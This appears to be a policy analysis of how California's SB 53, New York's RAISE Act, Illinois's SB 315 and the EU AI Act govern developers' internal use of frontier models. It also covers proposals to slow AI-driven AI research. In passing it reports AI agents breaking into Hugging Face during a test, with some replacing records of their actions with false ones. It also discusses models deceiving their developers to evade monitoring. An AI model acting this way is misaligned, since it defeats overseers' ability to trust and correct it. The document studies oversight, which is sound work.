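A developer can rewrite its own rules for internal use, so it matters whether any law would hold it to those rules. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in April 2025 and found that most uses of the word "deploy" could cover more than public release, and that a few definitions expressly included internal use. They still described the governance of internal use as apparently absent. By December 2026, California had a law in force that explicitly addressed internal use, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act probably covers internal use too, but only through a chain of definitions.

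The three state laws mainly require a developer to describe how it manages risk and to report some of what it finds. None of them sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop using a model.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

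The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model it only uses internally. Giving a model to partners for their own work counts as deploying it, but letting an evaluator such as METR test it does not. Under this definition, Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos Preview when it gave partners access in April 2026, even though the public could not use it.

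Internal use comes in through the safety framework, which every large developer must publish and follow. Among other things, the framework has to describe how the company:

- reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally"
- protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders
- manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

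The company chooses what to promise in its framework, but if it breaks those promises, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A published framework is therefore no longer purely voluntary, though a company can still weaken it. Anthropic replaced an important commitment in February 2026, and SB 53 allows a change like that if the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is also small, since $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes just over $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

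The definition of catastrophic risk covers many sources of danger but a much narrower range of harms. It includes a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it covers theft and internal accidents as well as misuse by customers. However, a single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

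Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The law doesn't specify what an assessment should contain or require the developer to hand over the underlying test results.

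A developer must also report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alteration or theft of them, that results in death or injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.
3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
4. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

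The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

It is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in would be reportable. There were no known deaths or injuries, which rules out the first and third kinds, and the known damage was far from catastrophic. The fourth kind arguably applies, because some of the agents tried to replace records of their actions with false ones, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But this behavior would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI itself would be the first to judge whether it did. Theft of a withheld model's weights might not be reportable either, at least until somebody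 was hurt.

Employees may notice problems that the company doesn't report. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they raise serious concerns with the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. SB 53 doesn't protect them if they tell an outside evaluator or a journalist. Most engineers who use an internal model every day would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

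### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amendment, copies most of California's wording on internal use. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which became the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

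Both states go further than California in one respect, because a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. This duty applies during training and internal use, before any release. The other duties have different triggers, and Illinois delays two of them.

| Duty | Trigger | Start in New York | Start in Illinois |
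|---|---|---|---|
| File a disclosure statement | Development, release or operation of a frontier model in the state | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Publish and follow a framework | Being a large frontier developer | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Send summaries of assessed risk from internal use | Internal use | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Report critical incidents within 72 hours | An incident, whether or not the model is public | January 2027 | January 2027 |
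| Publish a transparency report | Release to a third party | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Pay for a yearly independent audit | Being a large frontier developer | No such duty | January 2028 |

Illinois gives no separate start date for the summaries and incident reports, so those requirements should take effect with the Act itself. During 2027 a developer will have to send Illinois its summaries before Illinois requires it to publish the framework behind them. This probably matters little in practice, because the same companies will already need frameworks in California and New York.

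The disclosure statement mostly lists the company's owners, offices and contacts, so a regulator learns which developers to watch but not which models they have. New York's law also covers only models developed, released or operating at least partly in the state. A company could avoid the law by keeping a model away from its New York staff and computers, though many companies would find that inconvenient.

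New York's regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services, must approve any alternative to quarterly summaries. It can also make rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements, which gives it some room to respond to new kinds of internal use without waiting for the legislature. The final law has no whistleblower protections or outside audits, though earlier drafts had both, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

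Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets whatever material is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

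An auditor could discover that a company had let thousands of staff start using a model without first doing a review it had promised. But the audit measures compliance with the Act, which includes following the company's own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between a model and a system. A system combines a model with other components, such as an interface and tools, that let people use it. The Act applies to a company that "places on the market" either one, but only a system can be "put into service".

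"Placing on the market" means making something available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's "own use in the Union". A developer that gives its staff in Paris a new coding agent is probably putting a system into service, even if no customer sees it.

Pistillo uses Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, to argue that the Act also covers the model inside the agent. Under that recital, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market too. Models need tools and permissions to do much useful work, so most serious internal use would bring the model within the Act.

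The same recital, the European Union's *Recital 97*, has an exception for a model used in "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The exception seems to describe many internal-only models, but the recital also provides that models with "systemic risk", a category meant for those that could do harm on a very large scale, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the same interpretation. A frontier model very likely falls in that category, so its developer probably can't use the exception.

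This reading is fairly persuasive, but Pistillo calls the question open. Recitals help interpret a law but can't create duties on their own. Pistillo also considers a more direct argument, that "placing on the market" includes use in the developer's own business. The Commission's guidelines support this by listing use for "internal processes" as an example. But this interpretation strains the ordinary meaning of the phrase and would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

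A developer might also avoid the Act by limiting a model to its American staff, because it isn't clear what "in the Union" requires. Even then, the Act covers systems abroad if people use their output in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign company whose internal system produces AI research that its European staff then use.

The law has two exemptions for research. One covers systems and models that a company builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer might argue that this covers any model it uses only for AI research. Kwon and Casper think the exemption is for things like models built for safety experiments, and that using AI to speed up commercial model development counts as work on a product. Even on the developer's reading, a general-purpose model that also fixes bugs in the company's customer software would have trouble meeting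 the "sole purpose" test.

The other exemption covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. Testing can still cause harm, as when agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, though it is reasonable to require less paperwork for a half-trained model than for a finished one. If a company tests a model and abandons it before staff put it to work, the Act may never apply to that model. If the company does place the model on the market, its duty to manage systemic risk extends back to development.

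The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. It is voluntary and adds duties only for models the Act already covers. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest any of these texts comes to limiting internal use, though each company defines what is acceptable.

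The Code also treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so signatories have to test for it. They must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including serious cybersecurity breaches. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description much better than it fits California's four kinds of incident, assuming the Act covered the prototype.

Signatories also write a detailed Model Report, which describes how they use a model to develop or check other models. Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see only a general framework for internal-only models, because the Model Report is due when a model is placed on the market. That doesn't fit well with Recital 97. If putting an internal system into service counts as placing its model on the market, the developer should have to write a Model Report too.

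### One model under each law

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue trains a new model using more than 10^26 operations and never releases it. From January to June 2027, thousands of its staff in California, New York, Illinois and the EU use the model through a coding agent.

| Law | Does it cover the model? | What the company has to do | What it doesn't have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
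| California's SB 53 | Yes | Follow its framework, summarise its risk assessments about twice, report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish a report on the model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | File a disclosure statement, follow its framework, summarise its risk assessments about twice, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Name the model in its statement, or publish a report on it |
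| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | File a disclosure statement, summarise its risk assessments about twice, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Publish a framework or have an audit before 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Probably | Document the model, and assess and reduce its systemic risks | Comply if the scientific research exemption applies |
| EU Code of Practice | Only if the company has signed it and the Act applies | Find the risks acceptable before use, and report serious incidents | Get a regulator's approval before use |

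If the same six months had begun in January 2026, only California's law and the EU rules could have applied.

The company could give all its staff access on the first day and send its first summary three months later. None of the three states would require it to tell the public that the model existed. Use by thousands of people is surely "extensive". It is harder to say whether the word covers a team of 50 researchers who each ran 100 agents, though their agents might do more work and need more dangerous permissions.

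### Three gaps, and what later law did about them

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three structural gaps in how internal use is treated in the EU rules, California's and New York's laws, and a federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. SB 315 came six months later, so it is a useful check on whether lawmakers were closing the gaps.

The first gap is ambiguity about scope, which can let internal systems escape the rules. The clearest example is the federal bill, which would ban a developer from deploying a model without complying. It defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not apply to a model kept in-house. In the state laws, the main problem is that nobody has defined "extensively", including Illinois, which copied the word. The missing definition may matter less than Kwon and Casper suggest, because the quarterly summaries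 cover internal use of any extent. New York's regulator could also clarify the word through rulemaking.

The second problem is that compliance checks happen at fixed points while internal systems keep changing. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, but if the company treats each change as minor, nothing requires an earlier update. The EU's Code is stricter on paper, because new tools or more computing power can require a new report, but the company still decides whether a change is important enough to need one. Illinois's audit happens once a year, even less often than the summaries. An auditor might spot a pattern in a year of changes, but probably too late to prevent harm from a model that staff used for only six months.

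Third, regulators know far less than the companies do, and may not even know that an internal model exists. Kwon and Casper point out that this can become circular, because an agency often needs information to establish its authority over a company before it can demand that information. New York's filing requirement, which Illinois also adopted, helps solve this problem for developers, but neither state requires a list of models.

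Illinois made the most progress on this third gap, since an independent auditor will check a company's records from 2028. But the auditor works for the company, and the state can see only a redacted version of the audit report. California and New York have no independent way to verify the summaries they receive. All three states prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which should discourage lying if an employee or auditor is likely to expose it.

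### Proposals to slow internal use

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Those tools would have to exist before any government could require a slowdown. Companies automate AI development mainly with their own models, so rules about release would not do what the signatories asked for.

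*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific proposal. Amodei opposes a general pause but wants legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. Under the proposal, a company would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

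The wait would apply directly to internal use. If it had started when Anthropic's staff got Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, they could not have used the model to build its successor until between 25 April and 25 May, well after Anthropic's partners had begun using it. That would reverse the usual order, in which a company's research benefits from a model first.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The charge has some merit, because a rich company can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a new competitor can, and Anthropic already does some of what the plan would require. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. Their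 support suggests that the idea doesn't simply favour Anthropic, but the biggest companies would also be likely to agree if they all stood to gain.

The wait itself is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would most disadvantage whichever company had the strongest new model. Lawmakers could use a revenue threshold to exempt small competitors, as all three states have done for most of their duties. Even if Anthropic benefited, the wait could still reduce the risk.

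A more practical objection is that waiting slows research. In the invented example from section four, a company's second model raised its research speed from 1.9 times the old pace to about 3.6 times. With a 90-day wait, the company would lose three months of that increase, or about five months of work at the old pace. If the new model raised the speed only to 2.1 times the old pace, the same wait would lose it about two and a half weeks of work at that old pace. The wait therefore delays research most when a new model is a big improvement, which is also when testers have most reason to want more time.

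The burden could be smaller, because researchers can continue with older models, as OpenAI's researchers did when the company restricted Astra. But some of the delayed work would be safety research. Lawmakers could exempt it, but they would have to distinguish it from other AI research, and Kwon and Casper warn that this kind of line is difficult to draw. A line that is too strict burdens legitimate research, while one that is too loose lets companies relabel their work. Kwon and Casper also argue that oversight of internal use need not be a large new burden, because it can extend the precautions developers already take for released models.

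Compliance would be very difficult to check. An inspector can see whether a product is on sale, but could not easily tell whether a model had helped build its successor by writing a few lines of training code, grading some answers or suggesting an experiment in a chat. A company that improves its models a little every week might never have one that is clearly "much stronger" than the last. It would also be unclear whether each update restarted the wait.

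Kwon and Casper describe a choice lawmakers would face in writing any such rule. They could define the restricted activity by what a model does, which targets the danger well but relies on companies' reports. Or they could limit something easier to measure, such as the total computing power used to run a new model. That limit would be harder to evade, but it would also restrict harmless work and could miss a small amount of use that changed how the company trained its next model.

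Evaluators inside the companies would make either kind of rule easier to enforce. They would need enough expertise to understand what they saw. They would also need to be bound by strong confidentiality rules, because a leak could give a competitor valuable research. Evaluators couldn't be placed in a company in another country under a national law, which is presumably one reason the employees asked for an international effort.
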